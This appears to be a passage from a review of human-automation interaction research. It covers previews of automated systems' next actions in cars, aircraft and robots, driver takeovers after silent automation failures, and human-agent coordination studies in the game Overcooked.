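With signals to both senses, people first reacted about a quarter of a second sooner and started the turn almost 0.4 seconds sooner. Chu and colleagues think that sight and touch draw on partly separate stores of attention, and that a double signal is more likely to be noticed. The earplugs made no significant difference, but with 20 people in each group the experiment could have missed a small effect.

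The content of the signal mattered too. Some signals were plain alerts, some indicated which way to steer, and some showed where another car was approaching from. When participants received both symbol and vibration, they reacted fastest to the plain alert but manoeuvred most abruptly, with peak accelerations averaging 9.1 metres per second squared. When the signal showed where the other car was coming from, they reacted more slowly and the average peak fell to 7.6. Since a preview rarely needs a fast reaction, the informative signals are more relevant to previews than the plain alert.

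Vibration worked badly for instructions. When people had to work out which way to steer from the seat's vibrations alone, they took 2.94 seconds to start the turn, longer than with any other combination. Some participants also had trouble feeling the vibrations, while others found them strong. A buzz on the left side of the pilot's seat could prompt her to look at the screen, but it would be a poor way to tell her that the aircraft is about to turn left by 20 degrees.

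### Lines on the road and arrows on the floor

A drawing can be more precise than words when the preview concerns a place. *Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving on Driving Performance, Cognitive Load* (2024) describes an experiment on learning the racing line, the fastest path around a track. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), a thesis that appears to report the same experiment, lists four groups: ten people received no explanation, ten heard an instruction such as "Move the car to the left edge of the track", eleven heard the instruction and its reason, and ten saw a green line on the track and heard the reason.

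The people who saw the line reported the lowest cognitive load. Those who heard the instructions complained of "guesswork", because "the left edge" doesn't specify when to move or how far. The line apparently showed both and left people free to listen to the reason. Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of drawing the path, since both heard the reason. But the groups are small, and these people were learning where to go rather than checking where an automated car is going, as its supervisor must.

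For our pilot, the same division would mean drawing the turn as a line on the traffic map and speaking the reason, "traffic on the right." The line would show her at a glance whether the new course crosses the other aircraft's. But on a crowded map, a line for every planned turn might hide the aircraft she needs to see.

In a car, a designer can draw the planned path on the driver's view of the road. Avetisyan and colleagues cite a study in which a display marked other road users and the car's future actions on the road scene, and people trusted and accepted the automation more. Drawing in the main view saves the driver from glancing down at a panel and matching it with the road. But if the line is slightly out of place, a path that passes safely beside a cyclist may appear to run through her, and a bright line may draw attention away from a hazard next to it.

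A robot that moves among people has to inform bystanders who have no display. Some robots project an arrow or a patch of light onto the floor in front of them, which shows people where the robot is about to go, in the place where they would be in its way. The projection fails if boxes cover the floor, if daylight washes it out, or if nobody looks down. People can also misread it, because an arrow pointing left might mean that the robot will go left or that the person should.

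*Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a field study of automated cars at a crosswalk, compared gentle with aggressive braking, and displays with no displays, for both pedestrians and passengers. The external display raised pedestrians' confidence in the car with both kinds of braking, and gentle braking alone also raised it. The internal display raised passengers' confidence when the car braked aggressively, but made no significant difference when it braked gently.

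This suggests that smooth, early movement works as a kind of preview. A car that slows down well before the crosswalk shows the pedestrian that it will stop, without a light or arrow. Robot designers may get much of the benefit of a projected arrow by having the robot move aside early and visibly. A bystander who can't see the robot's wheels or guess its destination would still gain from the arrow. Higher confidence isn't always a benefit, because a pedestrian who trusts a display may step out in front of a car whose brakes are about to fail.

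### All the time or only when it matters

A drawn path is usually visible all the time, while speech comes in single announcements. Continuous displays help an operator follow the automation without waiting for a message. Avetisyan and colleagues cite work by Seppelt and Lee in which continuous feedback helped drivers stay involved in what the system was doing. But operators can easily miss a change in a constantly visible line, and the line will flicker if the automation keeps revising its plan.

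Fernandes and Sardinha dropped continuous messages after a pilot with eight graduate students. The agent's stated task changed so often that the students could not keep up, and they reported concentrating on the game instead. In the main experiment, the agent announced a task mostly when its teammate was likely to need to know, such as when the two were about to block each other, and waited at least six seconds between announcements. Only the pilot group saw the continuous version, so the study did not measure how much the change helped.

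People in cars also seem to prefer selective messages. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) describes an on-road study in which passengers preferred explanations in risky traffic over constant information about the car's behaviour. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports, probably from the same study, that explanations adapted to the risk also raised trust and perceived safety. *To Explain or Not to Explain* proposes scoring each moment of a drive from 0 to 1 for how necessary an explanation is, and this score could determine when the car gives one.

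*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of speaking selectively. In virtual reality, 41 people rode in the passenger seat of a simulated self-driving car. They watched the road, did a counting task with breaks on a phone, or watched videos on the phone. In one half of the session, a voice announced every event as it began. In the other half, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, whichever the researchers had judged suitable for each situation.

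Participants rated the selective voice as much less of an interruption (2.14 out of 7, compared with 3.71) and somewhat more appropriate (5.09 compared with 4.50). They trusted both equally. They rated the selective voice as less useful, because they saw less use in silence than in a message. When the voice waited 20 seconds, they found the message about as useful as an immediate one and less of an interruption.

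When an emergency vehicle approached, both versions gave the same message at the same moment, yet people rated the selective voice as slightly more of an interruption (2.46 compared with 1.90). Small differences in these ratings are therefore weak evidence. The differences where the voice waited or stayed silent were much larger, between 1.5 and 2.3 points, so they can't be explained in the same way.

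The most successful part of this design, holding a message until the person is free, doesn't work for previews. If the pilot is busy and the system holds "turning left 20°" for 20 seconds, the aircraft will already have turned, and the message will be feedback instead of a preview. The system could send the message earlier, during a pause in her work, but only if it has planned the turn far enough ahead. Otherwise it has to interrupt her or turn without telling her.

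The position of the message matters as well as its frequency. The game players overlooked text at the edge of the screen, and the nuclear crews who had separate displays of the automation's progress checked the plant less often. Both results support putting a preview where the operator already looks, but neither study compared the same preview in a panel and in the main view. A compromise would be a faint line always visible on the map, with a short tone whenever the planned turn changes. The pilot could then check the plan at any time, and the tone would alert her to changes.

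Showing fewer previews also makes their absence harder to interpret. In the experiment by Hamid and colleagues, some participants welcomed silence about things they could see for themselves, while others wanted the voice to confirm that the car had noticed them. People who had little trust in automated cars beforehand liked the selective voice less. If the autopilot shows previews only for turns it classes as important, the pilot can't tell whether an empty screen means that nothing important is coming or that the system has failed to detect another aircraft.

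## Taking over when the automation fails

A partly automated car is driving itself down a city street when a pedestrian crosses against a red light. The car has not detected her. The windshield display draws boxes around two people on the pavement and a line showing the car's path for the next few seconds. There is no box around the woman in the road, and the line runs through her. No alarm sounds, but the driver can see that the car will hit her unless he brakes.

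A car can't issue a takeover request for a hazard it hasn't detected. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, trace such silent failures to a mismatch between the road and the system's internal picture of it. They cite the 2016 crash of a Tesla in Florida and the 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona. The Tesla failed to detect a lorry turning across its path, and its driver died.

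According to *PADA-AD Test*, a paper on a standard test of takeovers, drivers of partly automated cars have to spot these situations and take over immediately. Without a display, this involves guesswork. A driver may see the pedestrian and notice that the car isn't slowing, but not know whether it will just brake late, as it has before. At 50 km/h, the car travels seven metres for every half second the driver waits to find out. The line lets the driver check the car's planned action while there is still time to change it.

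To use the boxes on the windshield, the driver has to notice that one is missing, which can be hard, as it was for the mission planners who overlooked a missing rain symbol. The line is easier to see, but it can be ambiguous. A car that has detected the pedestrian and is going to stop just short of her might also show a line towards her, so the display has to show braking as well as direction. Wang and colleagues did this by shading the car's current margin for braking and steering.

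### Timing a takeover without an alarm

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. Liang and colleagues found that some researchers define that start as the first physical sign, such as hands returning to the wheel, and others as the first deliberate input. Liang and colleagues use the deliberate input because the time drivers take to get their hands in place hardly changes between situations.

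Experimenters also have to decide how large an input counts as a takeover. They commonly use a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 percent of the way. Wang and colleagues set the steering threshold at 10 degrees, which ignores small corrections but records some takeovers later. Takeover times from two laboratories can therefore differ even if the drivers behaved identically.

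When automation fails silently, it makes no takeover request, so the driver's response time can't be measured from one. One solution is to measure how long the driver responds before the collision that would happen if he did nothing. Wang and colleagues call this the takeover lead time, which is unrelated to the lead time of a preview. If the driver brakes 1.5 seconds before the car would have hit a pedestrian, the takeover lead time is 1.5 seconds. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* similarly classifies steering faults by how soon the car would leave the road without a response.

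Drivers can take over quickly but badly, so researchers also measure takeover quality, for example through peak acceleration, swerving out of the lane, or the shortest time to collision afterwards. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 people took over in 18 simulated situations. Their reaction time averaged 3.12 seconds and did not change significantly with visibility, the gap to the car ahead or that car's acceleration. However, the gap and the other car's acceleration did affect how long they needed to bring their own car under control.

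Takeover quality is also hard to compare when some drivers crash. Suppose a display helps five drivers who would otherwise have reacted too late to avoid a crash. They probably brake hard and swerve, and their rough takeovers count towards the display's average. Without the display, they would have counted as crashes and been left out of the average. Experimenters who find no difference in quality between two displays should therefore first check how many drivers crashed with each.

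### Earlier tests of drawn paths

Engineers at a car maker tested whether constantly showing drivers the car's path helps them catch a silent failure. They put 48 of the company's employees in a moving simulator and analysed data from 44. The car drove itself along an urban expressway for about 20 minutes while the drivers kept their hands off the wheel, though they were told to watch the road. Near the end, the system failed to detect an object in the car's way.

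One group had a small diagram on the head-up display, with three marks that always showed where the car would be in its lane one, two and three seconds later. The other group saw an arrow only when the car was about to change its path. With the marks, 19 of 21 drivers avoided the object, compared with 13 of 23 with the arrow. The drivers with the marks also put their hands on the wheel earlier, on average 4.0 seconds before the collision would have happened, compared with 2.2 for the arrow group, and took over the steering 3.1 seconds before it, compared with 2.0.

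Both groups saw previews, so this comparison shows the benefit of having the plan constantly in view, not the benefit of a preview over none. The problem with selective previews is that the driver has to infer from a missing arrow that the car will go straight on.

On average, drivers reached for the wheel a full second before the object came within range of the furthest mark, which showed the car's position three seconds ahead. This suggests that they did more than watch for the marks to run into the object. Perhaps the constant marks kept them comparing the display with the road, so they were already suspicious. The researchers wondered whether the marks gave drivers a sense of agency over the car, which would fit Wegner's theory, but did not measure it.

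*Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield* (Jung, Labriola and Baek, 2023) tested a display of the car's planned path during silent failures. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. According to Wang and colleagues, the projected path improved drivers' takeover responses. *Walking the Line* announces an experiment led by Jung, probably the same one, and describes a comparison between drivers with and without the display, which is closer to the test a designer needs.

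*Augmented Reality Head-Up Display* (2022) also compared its display with a baseline. Its 52 participants supervised a partly automated car in a simulated city, where the car's speed control failed once and its steering failed once. Drivers whose display placed driving information at the matching spots in the road scene took over faster and crashed less often than drivers with the baseline display. Among drivers who avoided a crash, takeover quality did not differ between the displays. Crashes were still frequent with both, and the researchers concluded that partly automated driving in cities needs a fallback besides the driver. The display showed other driving information besides the planned path, so the gain can't be credited to the path alone.

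Researchers in Australia tested whether people can tell from a drawn path if someone should intervene. They showed 394 drivers photographs of traffic scenes with a path laid over the road, coloured green for accelerating, yellow for cruising and red for braking. The path was safe in some photographs and led to a crash in others. The drivers judged correctly 87 percent of the time, though they made more mistakes when the path was unsafe. Boxes around the road users that the car had detected made no difference, as one would expect, because they were the same whether the path was safe or not.

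People therefore understand a drawn path without much training. But the instructions told participants to answer "yes" when the path looked unsafe, and the photograph stayed on the screen until they answered. They took an average of 4.8 seconds to respond to unsafe paths, including the time to move a mouse and click. A driver looking at a line that shows the next five seconds of travel would have little time left to act. The study also had no version without a path, so some of the failures might have been obvious anyway.

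Displays that show the car's plan did better in all these experiments, but the experiments compared them with different things, and only some found fewer crashes. None of them separated the effect of showing the path from the effect of showing detected objects when the scene was moving and the car had missed something.

### Forty-eight drivers and six silent failures

Wang and colleagues tried to do this. They recruited 24 men and 24 women aged 23 to 42 who were familiar with driver assistance systems and had driven at least 5,000 km in the past year. The drivers sat in a moving simulator with a wide projected view of a city. The car appeared to drive itself, but the experimenters had driven and recorded the routes beforehand so that every driver would meet the same failures.

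Each driver had one of four displays throughout:

- No preview.
- Detected objects: coloured boxes with labels around the traffic signs, pedestrians and vehicles that the car had detected.
- Planned path: a see-through green line showing the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for the safety margin.
- Both the boxes and the line.

Half of the drivers with each display drove by day and half by night. After a practice drive that included one silent failure, each driver faced six more. Three involved hazards in plain view, such as a parked car pulling out or a construction zone, and three involved initially hidden hazards, such as a pedestrian behind an advertising board. The hazard, or a clue to it such as the board, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds. During a failure, the display gave no alarm and left out the box, drew the path through the hazard, or both, depending on the type of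 display.

After each event, drivers filled in questionnaires about situation awareness, trust and how safe they felt. Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their situation awareness 0.61 points higher than those with no preview, and 0.45 points higher than those who saw both the boxes and the line. Ratings ran up to 7 and averaged 5.2. Adding the line seems to have cancelled most of the benefit, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the crowded view was too much to take in.

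Trust followed a different pattern. It was 15.5 points higher with the planned path than with no preview, and 20.8 points higher with both the path and the boxes, but the boxes alone did not raise it significantly. These differences are large, since trust scores ranged from 0 to 91 and averaged 45.7, but they are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the planned path runs from 2.4 to 28.7 points.

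The type of display had no significant main effect on whether drivers took over (χ²(3) = 4.88). Lighting and the type of hazard mattered far more. With the other factors in the model held constant, the odds of a successful takeover at night were about one fifteenth of the odds by day, and they were about nine times higher for hazards in plain view than for hidden ones. For example, if drivers took over in 30 events for every one they missed during the day (97 percent), they would take over in two for every one they missed at night (67 percent).

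When drivers did take over, they did so late, with an average of 1.1 seconds left before reaching the hazard. At 50 km/h, that is about 15 metres, only slightly more than the 12 metres needed to stop with hard braking. Drivers had 0.6 seconds less at night than by day, and about 1.1 seconds more when the hazard was in plain view. The final model of the time left includes lighting, hazard type and situation awareness, but not display type.

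The paper counts a takeover as successful if the driver steered or braked before the collision. The simulator then paused and skipped to the next part of the route. A driver who touched the brake a fifth of a second before impact would therefore have been counted as taking over successfully, though a real car would have hit the pedestrian. The researchers acknowledge that they did not analyse how well people drove after taking over.

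### Situation awareness as the link

Wang and colleagues found that the display did not change the overall rate of takeovers, but it did change how closely takeovers followed situation awareness, a significant interaction (χ²(3) = 8.93, p = 0.03). For example, drivers who understood the situation well might take over much more often than those who didn't with one display, but only slightly more often with another. The test does not show which display had the strongest link between awareness and takeovers.

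The researchers then ran a path analysis, which splits a display's effect on takeovers into an indirect effect through situation awareness and a direct effect through any other route. In the indirect effect, the display raises awareness, and more aware drivers take over more often. Its size is the product of these two links. For detected objects, the display raised awareness by 0.840 units and each unit of awareness raised the tendency to take over by 0.512, so the indirect effect was 0.840 × 0.512, or about 0.43.

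The table below shows the results, with the sum of the two effects in the last column. The effects are in the statistical model's units, which don't translate into percentages.

| Display, compared with none | Through situation awareness | Direct | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | +0.431 | +0.009 | +0.440 |
| Planned path | +0.327 | −0.342 | −0.015 |
| Both | +0.209 | −0.018 | +0.191 |

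All three indirect effects were statistically significant, and none of the direct effects were. Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays improved takeovers mainly by improving situation awareness. Only the display of detected objects had a significant indirect effect on the time in hand. The effect of the planned-path display narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

In the row for the planned path, a direct effect in the other direction almost exactly offsets the gain through situation awareness, so the best estimate of the overall effect on takeovers is about zero. The direct effect is very uncertain, with an interval from −1.00 to +0.31, and may well be noise. But the two effects together are what one would expect if the line helped drivers understand the scene and also made some of them trust the car enough not to take over.

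The evidence that situation awareness improves takeovers is weaker than a path analysis diagram makes it look. The experimenters randomly assigned the displays but could not assign awareness. Drivers also rated their awareness after each event, when they knew whether they had taken over or crashed. A driver who had just braked in time may have rated her awareness higher because she succeeded. Wang and colleagues warn that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

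The researchers recorded brain and muscle activity to get a measure that didn't depend on people's opinions. Drivers who rated their awareness higher had weaker alpha waves (8 to 12 cycles per second) over the upper back of the head. Weaker alpha waves there are a common sign of visual attention, so this gives the ratings some support. However, greater awareness did not make drivers' muscles prepare any earlier, and the models in which displays affected brain activity through awareness fitted the data poorly.

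The paper contradicts itself about situation awareness at night. The results show that awareness was 0.25 points lower at night, but the discussion describes a "night-time vigilance effect" in which it was higher. The figures support the lower value. Drivers' muscles were more often ready to act at night, and drivers trusted the car less, so they may have been more wary without being more aware of the situation.

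### What twelve drivers per display can show

Wang and colleagues tested four displays on 48 drivers, so only twelve people used each display, and only six used it in each lighting condition. They calculated that the experiment had a more than 85 percent chance of detecting a large effect of the display, but only a 43 percent chance of detecting a medium one. The lack of a significant main effect on takeovers is therefore weak evidence that displays don't matter.

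There were also few missed takeovers to compare. The data summary lists 186 takeovers and 32 events without one, which makes 218 events, but 48 drivers with six events each should give 288. The paper does not explain the gap. If the 32 missed takeovers were spread evenly, each display would have had eight, and three or four inattentive drivers could change the ranking.

The researchers call their regressions exploratory because they tested many outcomes in a small sample. The firmest results are that the boxes improved situation awareness and the line improved trust, but a larger experiment might change the size of both effects.

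This experiment is harder to reconcile with the car maker's test, in which the constant path clearly reduced collisions. That test gave each person one failure after a long stretch of correct driving. Wang's drivers had practised on a silent failure and then met six more, so they probably watched the road closely whatever their display showed. If so, a preview had less to add. Real drivers, who may go for months without a failure, are more like the car maker's participants, though 20 minutes is a short time to become complacent.

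Another way to keep participants from expecting a failure is to include hazards that the car handles correctly. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), participants in a virtual-reality simulator ride in a car that overtakes other vehicles despite oncoming traffic. They meet two motorcyclists, one of whom the car will hit unless the participant intervenes, while the other rides along without conflict. The experimenters change the positions from trial to trial so that participants can't learn to expect a conflict with every motorcyclist.

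### More trust in a failing car

In Wang's experiment, drivers rated their trust just after the car had driven towards a hazard without detecting it. Those who saw the line trusted the car more than those with no preview, although a car that misses six hazards in one drive deserves very little trust. It is not clear that this extra trust helped them, since Colley et al. (2023) warn that trusting a system beyond its capabilities leads to overuse.

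The study using photographs in Australia had the opposite result. People's trust averaged 5.46 out of 7 when the drawn path was safe and 2.24 when it was unsafe. With the same display, their trust depended on what the car was about to do, as a well-calibrated operator's should.

The two experiments measured different things. The Australian drivers judged a single planned manoeuvre, with the path in front of them. Wang's drivers judged the system after the event, and may have been crediting it for showing its plan or for a drive in which they had avoided every collision. Being able to see what the car is going to do is a sensible reason to trust the display, but a poor reason to trust the car's ability to detect pedestrians.

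Higher trust does not always lead to worse takeovers. In the city experiment with the augmented-reality display, drivers trusted the system more and also crashed less often. But they knew they had to supervise the car, and the drive was short. Trust is more likely to do harm later, if a long run of correct previews leads drivers to stop checking the line.

Designers should therefore test whether trust falls when the system fails, as well as its average level. Wang and colleagues measured trust only around silent failures. Comparing a driver's trust after a failure with their trust after a correctly handled hazard would be a better measure of calibration than either score alone.

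### Failures that a display can't expose

A drawn path exposes a failure only if the driver can see something that the system can't. If the path runs toward a pedestrian in plain view, he can see that it is wrong, but if she is hidden behind an advertising board, the path looks right to him until she steps out. As one would expect, drivers in Wang's experiment took over less often when the hazard was hidden.

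The display can also repeat the automation's errors, because both depend on the same data. If the car has misjudged its position in the lane, it may draw the path in the wrong place on the windshield, so that a line heading for the kerb appears to follow the lane. The preview can then make matters worse, because a green line looks like confirmation that the car is steering correctly.

Some failures happen after planning. A car may detect a van and show a line bending left around it, then slide straight ahead on ice. The boxes and the line are both correct, so the driver can notice the fault only by comparing the line with the car's actual movement, and by then most of the lead time has gone. Wang and colleagues left out faults in the control of the car and sudden shutdowns, so we can't tell from their results how displays perform in such cases. A pilot would face the same problem if the display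 showed "turning left 20°" and the aircraft then banked too far.

A visual display also can't help someone who isn't looking at it. When 22 people watched a simulated automated drive for 40 minutes and looked out for cars that had stopped dangerously at junctions, their detection rate fell by more than 30 percent. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Louw and others in which drivers busy with another task responded more slowly to silent steering failures and strayed further from their lane. An alarm could draw such a driver's eyes back to the road, but only if the system detected a problem.

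Partly automated cars typically monitor whether drivers hold the wheel or look ahead, and warn them if they don't. The car can give these warnings even when it can't detect the hazard, because they don't depend on the faulty part of the system. But on a test track, requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel didn't make them steer earlier or keep them from crashing. Drivers did resume control safely when an automated system prompted them before the hazard came into view.

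A display of the next action therefore helps with failures that a watchful driver can recognise by looking at the road. Engineers have to handle other failures in different ways, such as comparing independent sensors or having the car slow down whenever the driver looks away.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, a false sensor reading set off the MCAS software, and the crews had no display of what it was doing. The final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee on the first accident, the crash of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, lists several contributing factors. MCAS relied on a single sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which left it vulnerable to a wrong reading. The replacement sensor on the aircraft had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair. The lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training made it harder for crews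 to respond properly.

The aircraft had two such sensors, one on each side. Boeing had intended an alert to appear when they disagreed, but had not enabled it correctly, so it did not work on this aircraft. The committee argued that without the alert, the pilots of earlier flights could not report the disagreement, and the maintenance staff lacked a clue that would have helped them find the bad sensor. It did not argue that the alert would have saved the crew.

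On the flight before the accident, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. They also knew nothing about MCAS, but they switched off the electric motor that moves the horizontal tail, which stopped the nose-down commands, and they landed safely. So pilots could recover without a display that named the software, provided they recognised what the aircraft was doing and knew which switch to use.

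The committee did not claim that a preview would have prevented the accident, and the evidence from drivers does not support that claim either. Any message explaining the nose-down commands would have relied on the same bad sensor. The disagreement alert, by contrast, compared two sensors, so it could reveal a false reading without the software having to detect its own error.

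## Working alongside an agent that announces its intentions

When someone works on a task at the same time as a software agent or robot, she needs a preview of its next action mainly to choose an action of her own that fits with it, rather than to catch its mistakes. Two cooks in a small kitchen have to coordinate in the same way. If both go for the last clean plate, one wastes a trip, and if both try to squeeze past the stove, neither gets through. A pilot and her autopilot instead take turns, so she watches while it flies, and it stops steering if she takes the controls.

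### The goal, the step and the movement

A cook could announce "I'm making onion soup", "I'm getting an onion" or "I'm going left", and all three could be true at once. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie separates them in a model of intentions that also draws on research into how people control their movements:

| Level | What it settles | In the kitchen | What a partner can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
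| Distal intention | The goal | Make the soup with two onions and a tomato | Start a different soup |
| Proximal intention | The present step | Fetch the tomato | Fetch a plate in the meantime |
| Motor intention | The movement | Go left, then up | Keep out of that corner |

The levels go out of date at different speeds. A soup may take 15 seconds, so a partner has time to plan around it, while a movement is over in less than a second. If the partner blocks the way to the tomatoes, the cook walks round her, which changes the motor intention but not the step or the goal.

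A program's "intention" is only the goal, step or move it has selected. The pilot's "turning left 20°" is closest to a motor intention, and "landing in Lisbon by noon" would be a distal one. Pagliari and colleagues suggest that AI systems should show people their proximal and distal intentions. Le Bars, Houdoyer and colleagues (2023), in *Sense of Agency in Human*, found that an indirect measure of felt control during a simulated automated drive was highest when the system explained both kinds of intention.

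### Sixty people and a simple cooking partner

Marin Le Guillou tested announcements at all three levels in a doctoral thesis at Aix-Marseille, *Explicabilité de l'agent artificiel* (2023). The thesis includes four studies with the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver as many soups as they can before time runs out. The cooks have to divide the work and stay out of each other's way.

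*Trusting Artificial Agents* (Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian, 2023) was the first study. Sixty people aged 20 to 35 each played 50 games of 50 seconds. Each participant controlled one cook, and a fairly basic planning program controlled the other. Half of the participants saw the program's distal, proximal and motor intentions on the screen, and the other half saw only the kitchen.

After the last game, participants rated their agreement with 23 statements on a five-point scale. These ratings produced scores for trust in the agent, the agent's share of the team's work, the quality of the partnership, and fluency (how smoothly the joint work went). People who saw the agent's intentions trusted it more (p = 0.028) and credited it with a larger share of the work (p = 0.019). Their fluency score was also higher, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.056), and the partnership score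 did not differ.

The team's scores did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.37). Le Guillou and colleagues had expected announcements to improve performance, but they remark that the graph of the scores looks, if anything, like a decline.

Participants who saw the agent's intentions also pressed fewer keys (p = 0.046) but carried out about as many useful actions, such as putting an onion in the pot. The researchers read this as a sign that they moved more efficiently and were more willing to coordinate. But moving more efficiently should eventually leave time to make more soup, and the scores show no sign of that. The participants may instead have stood still more often while reading or waiting for the agent.

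Across all participants, those who credited the agent with more of the work tended to score lower, and those who pressed more keys tended to score higher. In this kitchen, people apparently did better by getting on with the cooking than by coordinating with the agent, so announcements that encouraged coordination pushed them towards the weaker strategy.

The gain in trust is less certain than the paper's title suggests. A strict correction for testing four scores would require p-values below 0.0125, and none of the four was that low.

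### Handing ingredients to the agent

The second study is better evidence because it repeated the trust result and measured cooperation directly. *Communicating AI intentions to boost Human AI cooperation* (Berberian, Le Guillou and Pagliari, 2023) describes this study, which used a version of the game in which players could pass items to the agent. Of the 68 participants, those who saw the agent's intentions again trusted it more (p = 0.047) and devoted a significantly larger share of their actions to passing it items (p = 0.003).

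Their teams scored significantly lower. The participants helped their partner more, but it made poor use of the help. Berberian and colleagues think the agent's weakness is highly likely to explain why announcements did not improve performance.

In the third study in the thesis, which used a more skilled agent, announcements had less effect on both trust and behaviour. Perhaps people who see an agent cook well already have a reason to trust it, so its announcements add little. In Vantrepotte's dot task, too, reliability mattered far more than the confidence display. If this explanation is right, announcements raise trust most when an agent's performance gives people little reason to trust it.

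In the fourth study, which showed participants a single level of intention, seeing only the proximal or only the motor intention did not raise trust. People still behaved more cooperatively, and this time the team's performance did not suffer. The abstract reports no result for the distal intention alone, so it doesn't show whether knowing the agent's goal is what makes people trust it.

The abstract also gives no sample sizes or scores for the third and fourth studies, which makes the lack of a gain in trust hard to interpret. If the true effect is as large as the one in the first study, another experiment with the same sample size would fail to detect it about two times in five. The drop in performance may have disappeared because there was less to read, or because participants no longer believed they knew the agent's plans well enough to organise their own work around it.

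Berberian and colleagues report another experiment, with 100 people, that is not among the four in the thesis. In half of the games, only the participant could reach some of the ingredients, so the team couldn't succeed without her. In those games, people who saw the agent's intentions felt more responsible for the result. Their feeling of control also more closely matched how well the game had gone, which is probably more useful to an operator than a feeling of control that is always high.

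### Arrows that raised the score

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, found that previews can improve a team's score in the same game. Their agents had learned to play by trial and error and chose one move at a time, so they had no plan to announce. The researchers trained a second program on recordings of each agent's play to predict that agent's next three actions, and drew the predictions on the kitchen floor as arrows and icons.

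Each of 87 people played ten games, one with each of two agents in each of five kitchens. Some saw real predictions, some saw random ones, and some saw none. With the real predictions, teams scored significantly higher in four of the five kitchens, whichever agent they played with. Random predictions did not help, so the gain didn't come from having something extra to look at.

In games with people, between 60 and 87 percent of the predicted actions were correct, depending on the agent and the kitchen. The predictions covered only three steps, or 0.6 seconds at the game's speed of five steps a second, which is too short for a player to read even a brief sentence. An arrow is quicker to use because a player can see at a glance which way the agent is heading around a counter.

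In this version of Overcooked, two players who try to enter the same square both fail to move. Wang and colleagues report scores but not the number of these collisions. In recordings of the games, though, they found players using the arrows to keep out of the agent's way. In the fifth kitchen, where the arrows did not help, one cook could fill the pots while the other served, and their paths hardly crossed. That fits the idea that previews help by preventing collisions. However, everyone played this kitchen last, after eight games, and they may have learned from practice what the arrows would have shown.

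Players who saw real predictions scored higher than players without them and said they could anticipate the agent better, but they did not clearly rate the teamwork as more efficient. In the French kitchen, people's opinion of the agent improved but the score didn't. People's impressions of a team can evidently be wrong in either direction.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the opposite results. Wang's agents were probably better cooks than the planning program. Wang's arrows showed only movements, while Le Guillou's participants had three levels of intention to follow. Wang and colleagues also ran the game at half the speed to give players more time. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

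### Robots that show where they are going

A robot can also announce its intention by the way it moves. Bo, Bejarano and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Proactivity*, had 30 people carry an object to one of four delivery points, where a wheeled robot came to meet them. The robot behaved in one of three ways:

- It drove towards the person's current position.
- It drove towards the position where a program predicted the person would be 2.5 seconds later.
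- It steered between the delivery point the person seemed to be heading for and the one nearest to itself, so that its path hinted at a better meeting place.

The hint worked in 54 percent of the trials the researchers analysed for this. In those trials, people set off for one delivery point, then switched to another nearer the robot without the robot speaking. In 30 percent the robot gave way and went to the point the person had chosen, and in the remaining 16 percent it slowed down and asked.

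People rated the hinting robot higher for fluency, for doing the right thing at the right time and for contributing to the team's performance. They did not rate its speed as any less appropriate, although trials with it took 8.3 seconds longer on average. That is a long delay, since the robot could cross the five metres initially between it and the person in about 14 seconds. Bo and colleagues conclude that the signals improved efficiency, which is hard to reconcile with the extra time.

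The signals don't fully explain the better ratings either. The robot that predicted people's movements without trying to influence them also scored higher for fluency than the one that drove towards their current position. The participants also seem to have had no reason of their own to prefer one delivery point, whereas a mechanic who needs a part at bench 4 would be less pleased with a robot that kept drifting towards bench 3.

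Besides using ratings, researchers measure fluency by idle time, the time the person or the robot spends waiting. Suppose that in a 60-second job, previews cut the person's waiting from 12 seconds to 6 and the robot's from 20 to 10. The job may still take 60 seconds, because either of them may spend the saved time on unnecessary work.

Two robot experiments from 2025 used this measure. In *ProVox* (2025), a robot that helped people pack lunches suggested what to do next, showed and spoke its plan, and acted once the person confirmed it. It spent less time idle than a version that waited for each instruction. But that version made no suggestions, so the gain may come entirely from the robot's initiative rather than the announcement.

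In *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), a robot made small talk with some of its human partners and spoke only about the task with others. With small talk, the job took longer and both the people and the robot were idle for longer, but the time they spent actively working did not change. The result shows how speech can slow a team down without making anyone work more slowly, although small talk isn't a preview of the robot's next action.

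### Why people can trust a partner that slows them down

A player who helps the agent can lower the team's score. Suppose she delivers a soup every 12 seconds and the agent delivers one every 25. If they work separately for 50 seconds, she delivers four and the agent two. Now suppose she sees that the agent is about to fetch an onion and starts passing it ingredients, which takes 12 seconds of her time and cuts the agent's time per soup to 20 seconds. The agent still finishes only two soups in the 50 seconds, and she finishes three in her remaining 38. The team delivers five soups instead of six, although the game may well have felt more like teamwork.

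The same help doesn't reduce the total if the agent is fast. An agent that makes a soup in 10 seconds delivers five. If her help cuts this to 8 seconds, it delivers six, which makes up for the soup she gave up. She can't tell which case she is in from a preview of the agent's next step. She would need to know how good the agent is, and a clear announcement may make it seem more capable than it is.

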